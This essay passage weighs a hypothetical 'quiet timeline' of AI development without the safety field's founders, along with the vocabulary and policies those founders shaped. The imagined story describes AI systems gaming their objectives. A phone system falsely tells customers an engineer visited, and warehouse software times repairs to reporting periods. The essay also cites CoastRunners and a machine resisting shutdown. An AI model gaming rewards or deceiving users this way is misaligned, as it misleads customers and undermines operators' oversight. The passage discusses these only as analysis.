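One imagined timeline, from October 2025, leaves out DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Cloud-computing companies begin selling modest language models in 2021 as routine office infrastructure, and nobody calls them general. The models write procurement emails and take over help desks. In 2025 a telephone company rewards its system for the number of complaints it closes per minute, and the system learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found nothing wrong. A year later, software managing warehouse robots delays repairs until just after each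 reporting period ends. Companies patch these faults one by one and buy better dashboards. A few fund research on faulty objectives because breakdowns cost money.

By 2027 the companies in this story are spending billions on larger models. They catch up very fast because their hardware is newer and cheaper than what the real companies had when they began. Safety seems urgent only in 2028, when automated systems already make many decisions in business and infrastructure, so the late start leaves people less time to prepare.

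One reply to this story is that the world of 2025 would look much the same without Yudkowsky and Bostrom. On this view, AI would be perhaps six months to a year behind, with different people and companies in the lead, less attention to doom and less work on alignment. Philosophy courses already discussed thinking machines, Deep Blue's chess victory had been a major public event, and Kurzweil and Moravec had published dates by which they expected computers to surpass people. Yudkowsky introduced founders to funders, but many others were looking for similar partners and would have found them a little later.

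The disagreement comes down to whether engineers would have taken general AI seriously as a goal if a few people had not insisted on it. If the ambition was already widespread, somebody would have scaled up language models early, seen them as a step towards general intelligence, and been warned by somebody else that this might be dangerous. If the ambition came from a small group, then without that group companies could have owned very capable models for years and seen them only as better office software.

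There is some evidence on both sides. McAllester, Moravec and Legg's employer Goertzel all took general AI seriously independently of Yudkowsky. Yet most of the Asilomar panel did not expect general AI soon, and Altman recalled in 2023 that it had been far outside respectable opinion when DeepMind was seeking funding. A technology can also go a long time without enthusiasts. Defenders of the quiet timeline cite solar power, which they say people neglected for a couple of decades.

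Both histories are conjecture. The quiet timeline assumes that Russell and Hinton were never worried, although they were two of the people most likely to speak up. Both had their own reasons for concern, so at least one of them would probably have raised the alarm well before 2028. The reply relies on ideas that were in general circulation, but they had been for decades without producing a field. Its figure of six months to a year is not based on any calculation.

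The faults in the quiet timeline are still believable, since the telephone company's system does what the boat in CoastRunners did. Engineers would have met and studied such cases in any history, but they might have lacked a reason to treat them as early signs of something worse. In the real history, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave them that reason in 2016, and its authors had talked to people from both networks.

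### Words and policies

Present-day vocabulary depends on the founding figures more than anything else does. Bostrom supplied "instrumental convergence" and "orthogonality thesis", and Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for a system that is benevolent and benefits people. Yudkowsky's term later reached Selman, who had co-chaired the panel that found outsiders' warnings overdone. His slides list "Friendly AI by design" as a possible safeguard and credit it in brackets to his colleague Russell.

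Researchers could have described most of the danger without the founding figures' vocabulary. The Asilomar panel wrote of "loss of control" and of verifying how systems behave, and took "intelligence explosion" directly from Good. Researchers would have found it harder to explain why a machine with a harmless goal might resist being switched off, because nobody on the panel seems to have had a name for that argument, and people tend to pass on arguments that have names.

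Policies would have differed too. Horvitz suggested to The New York Times in 2009 that some research might take place in a high-security laboratory, an idea borrowed from biology. Selman pointed out that biologists had found it easier to agree, since their experiments posed an immediate risk that physical containment largely dealt with. He thought AI researchers could agree on banning autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the underlying technology would be much harder, because face recognition already existed and self-driving cars needed autonomy. He preferred built-in safeguards, such as a separate program to monitor a running AI system.

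Without the founding figures, the AI field would probably have given governments a list of priorities much like the Asilomar panel's. The panel's members wanted work on privacy, liability for autonomous systems' costly mistakes, and criminals who might use AI to study people and then attack them stealthily. Those priorities have lasted, since malicious use also came well ahead of existential risk in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey.
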